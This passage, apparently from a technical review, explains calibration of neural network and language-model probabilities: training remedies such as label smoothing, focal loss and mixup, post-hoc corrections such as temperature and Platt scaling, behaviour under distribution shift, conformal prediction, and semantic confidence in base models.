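The expectation is over new data. Suppose a network often outputs 0.7, but answer 1 is correct in only 60% of those cases. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the expected log loss in those cases by 0.023 nats, so the network fails the condition. If answer 1 is correct in 70% of them, no replacement does better than 0.7 under a proper loss. The same reasoning applies to every output value. A network can therefore satisfy the condition while its loss is far from the lowest possible.

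Real networks can satisfy the condition only approximately, and they can't carry out arbitrary adjustments. For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues consider changing the logit t to t + η(t), where η(t) is never larger than 4 in size and never changes faster than t itself. They call the largest possible reduction in expected loss the post-processing gap, and prove that

2ε² ≤ gap ≤ 4ε.

Here ε is a smoothed calibration error, defined as the largest absolute value of E[(y − f(x)) w(t)] over all weightings w that lie between −1 and 1 and change at most a quarter as fast as t. It differs from the smooth ECE of Błasiok and Nakkiran. If no permitted adjustment lowers the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, ε is at most 0.01, so a large ε means that some permitted adjustment would lower the loss noticeably.

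Even a model with the lowest loss of any model of its type can be badly miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes. Inputs from one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs from the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a logit that is linear in the input, so its predicted probabilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve that matches these values poorly. A nonlinear adjustment to the logit would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent one. A deep network can represent such adjustments with a few extra layers.

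Overfitted classifiers are miscalibrated on new data because training minimises the loss on the training examples, while calibration depends on the loss on new ones. A network that labels every training example correctly with a confidence near 1 is well calibrated on the training set. Adjusting its logits would not help there, but shrinking them would lower its loss on test data. When the training set is so large that training loss and test loss are nearly equal, minimising the training loss also minimises the test loss.

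Błasiok and colleagues prove that the condition is linked to calibration, but they argue only informally that modern networks meet it. They reason that if a simple adjustment could still improve the loss, further training or an extra layer would already have made it. Minderer and colleagues pretrained ResNets on up to 300 million images and found that ECE hardly changed with the amount of pretraining data. This result does not rule out a role for data, because all of those models were then trained further on the much smaller ImageNet, and temperature scaling had already removed the overall overconfidence that overfitting produces.

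Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to base language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They conjecture that pretraining already makes any improvement that is easy to learn. In their experiments, base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but models instruction-tuned with reinforcement learning were not.

### Changing the labels or the loss

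If the trouble comes from logits that can always gain by growing, one remedy is to give them a finite target. Label smoothing does this by moving a small share α of each training label from the correct class to all K classes equally:

smoothed label for class k = (1 − α) yₖ + α/K

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With 100 classes and α = 0.05, the target is 0.9505 for the correct class and 0.0005 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9505/0.0005), or about 7.6, and it rises if the gap grows any larger.

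*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that label smoothing reduced the ECE of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024, close to the 0.021 achieved with temperature scaling. With α = 0.1, ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.035 for an ImageNet classifier and from 0.056 to 0.019 for an English–German translation model. But the translation model had a worse log loss than it did without smoothing, and no choice of temperature made up the difference.

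Another drawback of label smoothing is that it pushes the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value. A network trained on ordinary labels may give a picture of a toy poodle a higher logit for "miniature poodle" than for "tench", a kind of fish. Label smoothing penalises that difference. Müller and colleagues saw the effect of this lost information when they trained small "student" networks on the outputs of larger "teachers" that recognised handwritten digits. A teacher trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes that this harm is general, and argues that the benefits for the teacher usually outweigh it. The concern remains when networks are compared with people, because human errors also tend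 to favour the more similar wrong answers.

Focal loss keeps the ordinary labels and reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p,

where γ is a number chosen in advance. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary log loss. Mukhoti and colleagues derive how much focal loss changes the gradient, the signal that determines each weight update in the last layer. With γ = 3, the gradient is about 1.3 times that of log loss at p = 0.1, but only 0.4% of it at p = 0.9. The pressure to enlarge the logits therefore almost vanishes once an example is safely correct.

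They compared several losses on the same networks. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and for a language network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative:

| Training loss | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: test error | Tiny-ImageNet: ECE | Tiny-ImageNet: test error | Film reviews: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.175 | 23.3% | 0.153 | 49.8% | 0.074 |
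| Log loss with label smoothing (α = 0.05) | 0.078 | 23.4% | 0.152 | 47.1% | 0.048 |
| Brier score | 0.065 | 23.4% | 0.044 | 53.2% | 0.090 |
| Focal loss (γ = 3) | 0.051 | 22.8% | 0.019 | 49.7% | 0.161 |

Focal loss did best on both sets of images and worst on the film reviews. The best temperature for the focal-loss model on the reviews was 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities, so the model was underconfident. On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing and plain log loss had almost the same ECE, but the best temperature was 0.7 with smoothing and 1.4 without it, so the network trained with smoothing was also underconfident, while the one trained without it was overconfident.

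Focal loss is also not a proper scoring rule, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge. When every input has one certain label, a network still minimises the loss by giving that label a probability of 1. When labels are uncertain, the probabilities that minimise the loss can differ from the true ones. If one of two answers is correct 70% of the time, a network minimises focal loss with γ = 3 by giving that answer a probability of about 0.56. This makes focal loss a poor choice for estimating the spread of human answers, unless a later correction removes the distortion.

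Mixup creates each training example by blending two random images and their labels in the same proportions, λ and 1 − λ. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label (0.7, 0.3), and the loss on it is lowest when the gap between those two logits is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Training on blends therefore teaches the network to give moderate probabilities. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that mixup gave better calibration than ordinary training on several image and text datasets, with little extra computation. On ImageNet, accuracy was also about 0.4 percentage points higher than with the other methods they tried.

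Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the calibration benefit came from the blended images or the blended labels by mixing the images but giving each blend only the label of the image with the larger share. The benefit did not appear, which supports their view that all-or-nothing labels contribute to overconfidence. Strong mixing, in which many blends are close to half and half, made networks underconfident. This and the label-smoothing results make the training recipe a plausible source of the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues measured.

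All three methods soften the training signal without using information about which examples are ambiguous. Labels from several people can supply that information. In *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification*, Koller, Kauermann and Zhu (2022) used satellite images that ten experts had sorted into types of urban area and vegetation. They trained one network on the majority vote and another on the shares of the votes, using KL divergence as the loss. If seven experts choose one class and three choose another, the best logit gap under vote shares is again 0.85, but if all ten agree, there is still no finite best gap.

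Koller and colleagues report that training on the vote shares improved both calibration and accuracy on new cities. However, they calculated ECE by treating the majority vote as correct, a practice Baan and colleagues criticise, so a lower value doesn't directly show that the network learned the experts' uncertainty. The main drawback is the labelling, which requires ten votes for every item.

### Averaging over networks or weights

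A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, usually with the same design, that start from different random weights and train separately. Suppose five networks classify an image with two possible labels. If all five give the same label a probability of 0.95, so does the ensemble. If one of them gives 0.95 to the other label instead, the ensemble's confidence falls to 0.77. Averaging lowers confidence mainly where the networks disagree, whereas dividing the logits by a temperature affects every prediction.

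An ensemble's log loss is never higher than the average log loss of its members, because −log p is convex. Its average confidence is also never higher than their average confidence, since members that prefer different answers partly cancel out. Both properties help when the members are overconfident. When label smoothing or mixup has already made them underconfident, averaging can make calibration worse, particularly because the ensemble is often more accurate than its members. An ensemble of five networks also needs about five times as much computation as a single network, in training and in use.

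Approximate Bayesian methods average the predictions from many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. A common version, the Laplace approximation, trains one network and then models the plausible weights as a bell curve around the trained ones. The curve is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss. In a problem with two answers, a logit of 4 means a probability of 98%. If the plausible weights give logits that vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is about 93%. The average is lower because logits above 4 can raise the probability by only about 2 percentage points, while logits below 4 can reduce it by much more.

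*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses the Laplace approximation and empirical Bayes in a simplified network, where the relationship between outputs and true probabilities can be calculated. The network's first layer stays random and only its last layer is trained. In this setting, the Laplace approximation is always less confident than the network it starts from and makes the same errors. Empirical Bayes averages over the weights and chooses the strength of regularisation that makes the training data most probable. It was well calibrated even with many more parameters than examples, but its error rate was higher than that of a network regularised for accuracy. These results assume random inputs and an untrained first layer, so they may not carry over to deep networks. Averaging over the weights of a large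 network also takes a lot of computation.

### How image-text training sets the scale of the logits

CLIP, from OpenAI, and SigLIP, from Google, are models that learn from images paired with captions, without a fixed list of classes. Each model turns every image and caption into a vector of length one and measures how well an image and a caption match by their dot product, which lies between −1 and 1. This range is too narrow for the similarities to serve as logits. If an image had a similarity of 1 with its own caption and −1 with 32,767 others, the softmax would give the right caption a probability of only 0.0002.

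Both models therefore multiply the similarities by a positive number, which acts as an inverse temperature and is learned along with the other weights. CLIP starts this multiplier at about 14 and caps it at 100. With similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20, the best match gets a probability of 0.50 when the multiplier is 14 and 0.88 when it is 100.

For each image, CLIP's contrastive objective applies a softmax over all the captions in the training batch and minimises the log loss of the correct one. It does the same over images for each caption. SigLIP instead classifies each image-caption pair in the batch separately as a match or a mismatch. It adds a learned bias to the pair's scaled similarity and applies a sigmoid to get the probability that the two match. The bias starts at −10 because almost all pairs in a batch are mismatches. It shifts every logit equally, so it doesn't change the output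 of a softmax applied to them later.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two objectives lead to the same logits up to a constant:

logit = ln [ p(image, caption) / (p(image) p(caption)) ] + constant

The ratio compares how often an image and a caption occur together to how often they would if paired at random. A softmax over several captions then gives the right probabilities if the captions were equally likely before anyone saw the image, but it does not account for some captions being more common than others.

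Real models only approximate this solution. Log loss tunes the multiplier, within CLIP's upper limit, for the comparisons made in training, most of which are between unrelated web captions. A test may require a choice among dog breeds or among four related pictures, and a different multiplier may work better there. Measurements of CLIP's calibration on ImageNet class names are mixed. Minderer and colleagues judged it well calibrated for its accuracy, whereas *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* found CLIP models overconfident both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes.

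## Recalibrating a trained network

Changing the loss or averaging several networks requires control over training, but anyone with a trained network and some labelled examples can correct its outputs. The most common correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested the calibration of two-outcome probabilities by checking whether the best inverse temperature differed from 1.

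### Fitting the temperature

The user first freezes the network's weights and computes its logits for labelled examples not used in training. A numerical search then finds the temperature T that gives these examples the lowest negative log-likelihood. The user divides the logits of every new input by T before the softmax, and finally measures calibration on fresh examples.

Suppose a network chooses between two options, and the top option's logit is always 4 higher than the other's. The softmax turns this gap into a confidence of 98.2%. If only 88% of the held-out answers are right, the gap that matches this accuracy is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so the temperature T is 4/2, or about 2. Dividing the logits by T lowers the log loss from 0.50 to 0.37 nats. Real networks produce gaps of many sizes, and the fitted T is a compromise between them.

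Fitting one number takes little data. In this example, 1,000 held-out answers would give a 95% interval for T of about 1.8 to 2.2, and 100 answers would give 1.5 to 2.9. The best value is also easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of β, and that it has exactly one minimum if the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as β grows, so the best temperature is zero and every answer would get a probability of 1. This can easily happen by luck, since a network that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 examples. Limiting β to at most 1 keeps the fitted temperature from falling to zero.

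The temperature T that minimises log loss on the held-out examples makes the average loss equal the loss expected if the adjusted probabilities were correct. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead choosing T so that average confidence equals accuracy. On eight image classifiers, minimising log loss gave temperatures between 1.07 and 2.14, and matching confidence to accuracy gave temperatures between 1.16 and 2.28. For each classifier, the two resulting ECEs differed by at most 0.005. For the most overconfident network, ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.053 with log loss and to 0.048 with confidence matching.

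### What a change of temperature does to the probabilities

Raising the temperature makes the output for any single input less certain by almost every measure. Mattei and Loureiro show that the output's entropy never falls. They also cite an older theorem implying that the combined probability of the k most likely options never rises, for any k.

Raising the temperature moves each two-class probability toward 0.5, but it can move the average over many inputs away from 0.5. Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one photograph in three and 0.3 for the others, an average of 0.50. At T = 2, these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.40, and the average rises to 0.51.

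In text generation, raising the temperature T can lower the entropy of the complete text, because users normally apply the temperature to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro describe a toy language model that writes two tokens. If it starts with the slightly more likely first token (51%), the second is almost a coin toss. If it starts with the other one, the second is nearly certain. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the model start with the less likely token more often, so the entropy of the complete text falls from 1.08 to 1.05 nats.

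Temperature scaling also changes the probabilities as little as possible for a chosen entropy. Among all distributions q with that entropy, the rescaled one has the smallest KL(q ‖ p) from the original distribution p, provided that p has a single most likely option and gives every option a positive probability. This makes temperature scaling a natural choice when the relative sizes of the logit gaps are right and only the overall level of certainty is wrong.

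### Corrections with more parameters

Other methods can correct errors that do not come from the overall scale of the logits. In the table, z is a logit, p is the network's original probability, K is the number of classes and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With two classes, z is the difference between their logits.

| Method | New probability | Numbers to fit | Can the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
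| Temperature scaling | softmax(z/T) | 1 | No |
| Platt scaling (two options) | σ(az + b) | 2 | Yes |
| Histogram binning | frequency of the class in the bin containing p | One per bin | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | m(p), a step function that never decreases | One per step | Yes |
| Vector scaling | softmax with aₖzₖ + bₖ in place of zₖ | 2K | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(Wz + b) | K(K + 1) | Yes |
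| Dirichlet calibration | softmax(W ln p + b) | K(K + 1) | Yes |

Platt scaling adds a shift b, which corrects a network that consistently gives one class too much probability. For example, training that counts every case of a rare class three times tends to add ln 3, or about 1.1, to the logit for that class. A shift of −1.1 removes this error, but temperature scaling cannot, because a logit of 0 stays at 0 whatever the temperature. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports such a failure in models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Temperature scaling could not correct the two-peaked probabilities that class weighting produced, while Platt scaling halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models.

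Platt scaling fits two numbers, which takes little more data than fitting one. It fails when the correct log odds are not a straight-line function of the logit, which can happen even in simple problems. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different variances. If the classifier is a logistic regression, the right correction includes the square of the logit.

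Histogram binning sorts the held-out probabilities for a class into bins and replaces each probability with the frequency of that class in its bin. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error, but every bin needs enough examples to give a reliable frequency. The method gives all inputs in a bin the same probability, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of a boundary can get quite different ones.

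Isotonic regression chooses the steps from the data, but never gives a higher original probability a lower new one. Suppose four held-out examples have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for a class, and only the second and fourth belong to it. The outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1. The middle two decrease, so the algorithm replaces both with their average and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. In the example, overfitting could make the log loss infinite, because a later input with an original probability of 0.6 would get a new probability of 0 but might still belong to the class.

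With more than two classes, users of binning or isotonic regression usually fit a separate correction for each class and then divide the results by their sum. The separate corrections can reorder the classes. If "cat" goes from 0.45 to 0.38 while "dog" goes from 0.40 to 0.44, "dog" becomes the top answer. The division can also spoil the calibration each correction achieved.

Vector scaling, matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration adjust all the classes together. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) applied temperature scaling to an image classifier on CIFAR-10, after which a statistical test did not reject its confidence calibration. But its probabilities for one class were wrong in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were systematically wrong in the opposite direction. Vector scaling can correct such errors by giving each class its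 own multiplier and shift, if the held-out data contain enough examples of every class.

Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class affect the probability of another, which helps when a network often confuses two particular classes. Dirichlet calibration does the same with the logarithms of the probabilities, so it works for classifiers that have no logits. Kull and colleagues derived its formula by assuming that the network's outputs for each true class follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. For 100 classes, both methods fit 10,100 parameters, and they overfit badly unless there is a penalty on large weights or the held-out set is very large.

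### Which corrections work best

Guo and colleagues compared most of these methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset. The table gives the ECE for five of them:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.022 | did not converge |
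| Car models, ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.105 |
| Film reviews, TreeLSTM | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Reuters news, DAN | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 19 cases and was usually close to the lowest in the others. Vector scaling gave similar results because its fitted multipliers were almost the same for every class. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had 10,100 parameters to fit with only 5,000 images, and it left the network worse calibrated than before. Guo and colleagues concluded that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small held-out set, even with a regularization penalty.

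Later work overturned that conclusion. Kull and colleagues penalised the shifts and the weights between different classes, and found that matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration often beat temperature scaling, including on problems with 100 classes. In 2025, Berta and colleagues proposed structured matrix scaling, which applies a temperature first and then fits a matrix, with separate penalties for the shifts, the multipliers of single classes and the weights between classes. The penalties are strong when data are scarce, which keeps the result close to plain temperature scaling.

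For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.602 nats and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608. Matrix scaling without a penalty raised the loss by 35 nats. Dirichlet calibration raised it by 0.40, probably because Berta and colleagues used one default penalty instead of choosing it for each dataset, as Kull and colleagues recommend. For LeNet, an older five-layer network, temperature scaling lowered the loss by 0.134 and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.273. The additional parameters therefore helped little on the very overconfident ResNet but doubled the improvement on LeNet, which was closer to calibrated.

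The implementation can matter as much as the choice of method. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, the original temperature-scaling code from Guo and colleagues raised the average log loss by 0.028 because its search did not converge properly, while another implementation lowered it by 0.015. The original code has since been fixed.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranks methods by how much they reduce the Brier score on test data. Recalibration cannot improve a network's resolution, so any reduction must come from better calibration. For problems with several classes, structured matrix scaling ranked first on average. Unpenalised matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on a single temperature. For two classes, Platt scaling on the logits and a version that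 adds the squared logit were both among the three best methods.

Binning methods often lowered ECE while making the Brier score worse than it was without correction. ECE is computed with bins and doesn't account for the information that binning discards, which is a good reason to distrust the strong ECE results for histogram binning in the 2017 table. The benefit of recalibration also depends on the starting point. On image problems with several classes, uncorrected networks outperformed other methods in fewer than 20% of comparisons. On two-class tabular problems with older types of model, uncorrected models did so in about half, and no method consistently improved on them.

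ImageNet was too large for the matrix methods because its 1,000 classes would have required fitting about a million parameters. Vector scaling worked there on log-probabilities but never helped when Berta and colleagues applied it to the raw logits. Adding a constant to all of an input's logits doesn't change the softmax, but it does change the result once each class has its own multiplier.

### What one temperature cannot correct

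A single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, down if it is above 1 and up if it is below 1. The section on measuring calibration used 100 predictions in three groups, with confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 and accuracies of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. If each prediction is a choice between two options, the best temperature is 1.97, which changes the confidences to 0.82, 0.64 and 0.53. ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but the least confident group, which was already underconfident, becomes slightly more so.

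Ensemble temperature scaling, the best method on ImageNet in *CalArena*, can raise some confidences and lower others. It takes a weighted average of the rescaled probabilities, the original probabilities and an even split over the classes, with weights fitted on the held-out data. With T = 0.5 and weights of 0.6 on the rescaled probabilities and 0.4 on the even split, the three confidences become 0.80, 0.74 and 0.56. None of the three parts of the average changes the order of the options, so the top answer stays the same.

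Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form softmax(Wz + b), where z is the vector of logits, that never changes the top answer. The same holds if z is the vector of log-probabilities. A more flexible method that preserves the network's answers therefore has to be nonlinear. They recommend a temperature over matrix scaling or Dirichlet calibration for very accurate classifiers, whose answers a correction could easily make worse. For a network that often confuses two classes, keeping every answer is a drawback because the correction can't fix wrong answers.

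Another nonlinear option is to train a small network to compute a separate temperature T(x) for each input. Suppose predictions with a logit gap of 4 are correct 98% of the time for sharp photographs and 73% of the time for blurred ones. The right temperatures are then about 1 and 4, and no single T suits both. This network needs enough labelled examples of both kinds, and it can overfit.

Temperature scaling cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from one the network misclassifies. Suppose a network gives "wolf" a logit 4 higher than "dog" for two photographs. One is so blurred that annotators split evenly between the two labels, so the right probability for "dog" is 50%. The other is a sharp picture of a dog, so the right probability is nearly 100%. A single temperature T gives both photographs the same output. An input-dependent temperature can bring the probability of "dog" to 50% for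 the blurred photograph, but it cannot raise it above 50% for the sharp one, because it never puts "dog" ahead of "wolf". This distinction matters for temperatures fitted to human answers, which later sections discuss.

### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the later test examples come from the same distribution. If they do not, the same logit gap can correspond to a different accuracy. In the example with a gap of 4, a temperature of 2 is right because 88% of the answers are correct. If only 73% are correct on new data, the scaled gap should be 1, which requires a temperature of 4. Keeping T = 2 leaves the network overconfident by 15 percentage points. If the new data are easier and 98% of the answers are correct, the same temperature makes the network underconfident by 10 points.

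Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured the effect on four post-trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. They compared temperatures from a matched set of questions with temperatures from a different domain, for which they used Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset. The table shows the resulting ECEs, along with those for CALM, a method that they propose as a remedy:

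| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, other domain | Temperature, same domain | CALM, other domain | CALM, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.253 |

For two of the four models, a temperature fitted on the wrong domain was worse than no correction. For OLMo, it worked almost as well as one fitted on the right domain, so the effect is hard to predict without labels from the new data.

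CALM, published in August 2026, changes the model itself. It is a bilevel method, meaning that it solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to train the model's weights with log loss after giving every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and shift. The outer problem is to choose the multipliers and shifts that maximise the entropy of the model's outputs on held-out inputs. An exact solution would take too much computation for a large model, so CALM approximates it with ordinary gradient steps.

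The outer problem needs no labels, which Jin and colleagues hoped would make the result depend less on one dataset. Outside the training domain, CALM beat temperature scaling for three of the four models. But it also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and its results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. Maximising entropy makes sense only for an overconfident model, and unlike log loss, entropy can't be used to tell when confidence has fallen far enough. When fitted on labelled questions from the right domain, temperature scaling gave every model a lower ECE than CALM did and left accuracy unchanged. Fitting one number takes little data, so labelling a few hundred new examples and refitting T is usually better.

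Labels from a new domain are sometimes unavailable. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) writes that existing methods for this situation often fail when the new domain differs greatly from the old one. Penso instead estimates the network's accuracy in the new domain from its accuracy in the old one and the difference between the two, then uses that estimate to calibrate the network's confidence without new labels. The condition of Clarté and colleagues requires labels only to measure overall accuracy, since average confidence can be computed from unlabelled inputs. The quality of the calibration is limited by the quality of the accuracy estimate.

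Wrong labels in the held-out set cause a similar problem, which Penso studies in medical images. In the example with a gap of 4, if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the network appears to be right 80.4% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted temperature is 2.8 instead of 2. If the rate of wrong labels is known, one can calculate the true accuracy from the apparent accuracy. Penso's correction uses an estimate of the noise in this way.

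### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. In a simple version, the user scores each of 99 labelled held-out examples as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. The 90th-smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains the labels with a probability of at least 0.15, so an output of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) gives a set of two labels and (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) gives a set of one.

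The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the network's probabilities are uncalibrated or make no sense, but poor probabilities lead to larger and less useful sets.

The 90% is an average over inputs. A method that includes the right answer for 95% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones meets the target if four out of five inputs are easy. The threshold can fail when the distribution changes, as a fitted temperature can. The sets don't give the probability of each member, so a rule such as raising an alarm above a probability of 0.8 still needs calibrated probabilities.

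## Getting calibrated probabilities from language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so a user first has to decide which number to treat as its confidence. Researchers use "confidence" for at least four quantities. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.50, "It's Paris" with 0.20, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.15, and some sentence about Lyon with the remaining 0.15. The most likely string has a probability of 0.50, but the meaning "Paris", summed over its three phrasings, has a probability of 0.85. The next token after "The capital of France is" may be "Paris" with a probability of 0.98. The model might also write "95%" when asked how sure it is.

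### Four quantities called confidence

The softmax directly gives the probability of the next token. This probability works well when the whole answer is one token, as in a multiple-choice question, where the evaluator can apply a softmax to only the logits of the letters A to D. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, extend the idea to open questions by asking the model whether its own answer is correct and dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

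The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "New" has a probability of 0.6 and "York" then has 0.9, "New York" has 0.54. Longer wordings tend to score lower simply because more probabilities are multiplied together. When the user supplies a list of permitted answers, their probabilities can add up to less than one. Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the rest belongs to other text. Dividing each probability by the list's total makes them add up to one. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the divided probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the raw products did.

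The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. There are too many wordings to list, so researchers sample many answers, group those that mean the same and use each group's share of the samples as the estimate. With 50 samples, the estimate for a meaning whose true probability is 0.70 has a standard error of 0.06. The largest group's share also overestimates the probability of its meaning on average. If there are only two possible meanings and they are equally likely, the larger group will hold about 56% of the 50 samples on average.

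The fourth quantity is the number the model writes when asked for its confidence. It is ordinary generated text, and the softmax does not guarantee that it matches the other three.

| Confidence in | How to obtain it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | Read the softmax at one position | Logits or log-probabilities of the candidate tokens |
| A whole answer | Multiply its tokens' probabilities | Log-probabilities of every token in the answer |
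| A meaning | Sample, group and count | Text only, but dozens of replies at temperature 1 |
| A stated number | Ask for it | Text only, one reply |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its logits. Commercial models give less access to them, and a newer model may give less than an older one. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) obtained log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 but had none for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 in their setup. Access can also depend on the interface, so the documentation for the exact version is worth checking before building a method on token probabilities.

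Partial access to a model's probabilities also causes problems. Some interfaces return only the 20 most likely tokens, and Xie and colleagues count any option outside that list as having a probability of zero. Brom tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability, rounded to two decimals, for each option the caller supplies. Rounding turns a probability of 0.004 into 0.00, which makes the log loss infinite if that option is correct.

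### Calibration over meanings in base models

In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest test of the third quantity, which they call semantic confidence. They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, including both base models, trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models).

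For each question, they put five example questions with answers in the prompt and sampled 50 replies at temperature 1. They then grouped equivalent replies, using a program to extract the final number from short maths answers and a second language model to judge which other replies meant the same thing. The semantic confidence was the largest group's share of the replies, and the answer counted as right if that group matched the reference. They did this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset and computed a smooth ECE with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05. Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought).

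Pretraining scores a model only on predicting the next token, so there was little reason to expect its probabilities over meanings to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration by extending the link between calibration and local loss optimality from classifiers to text. A model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time could lower its log loss by reducing its confidence to 60%. A language model would do this by multiplying the probability of every string with the top meaning by 0.64, then rescaling the probabilities of all strings to add up to one. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

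A language model would have to make that adjustment one token at a time. Write g for the probability that the answer will end up with the top meaning, given the text so far and a candidate next token. The adjusted probability of the candidate is proportional to

p(candidate | text so far) × (1 − 0.36g).

A token that commits the answer to the top meaning keeps 64% of its weight, one that rules that meaning out keeps all of it, and one that leaves its chance at 70% keeps 75%. The only new quantity the adjustment needs is g, the chance that the model's answer will have the top meaning if it chooses a given token. To estimate g, the model has to predict only its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. If it can already do this, the adjustment takes a small extra circuit, which the model probably learned in pretraining. If it can't, the adjustment is hard to learn and the miscalibration may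 remain.

The proof covers the equivalence between calibration and loss. The claim that pretraining makes every easy improvement rests on more than 650 experiments and on proofs of weaker statements. Nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with model size, but they measured next-token probabilities.

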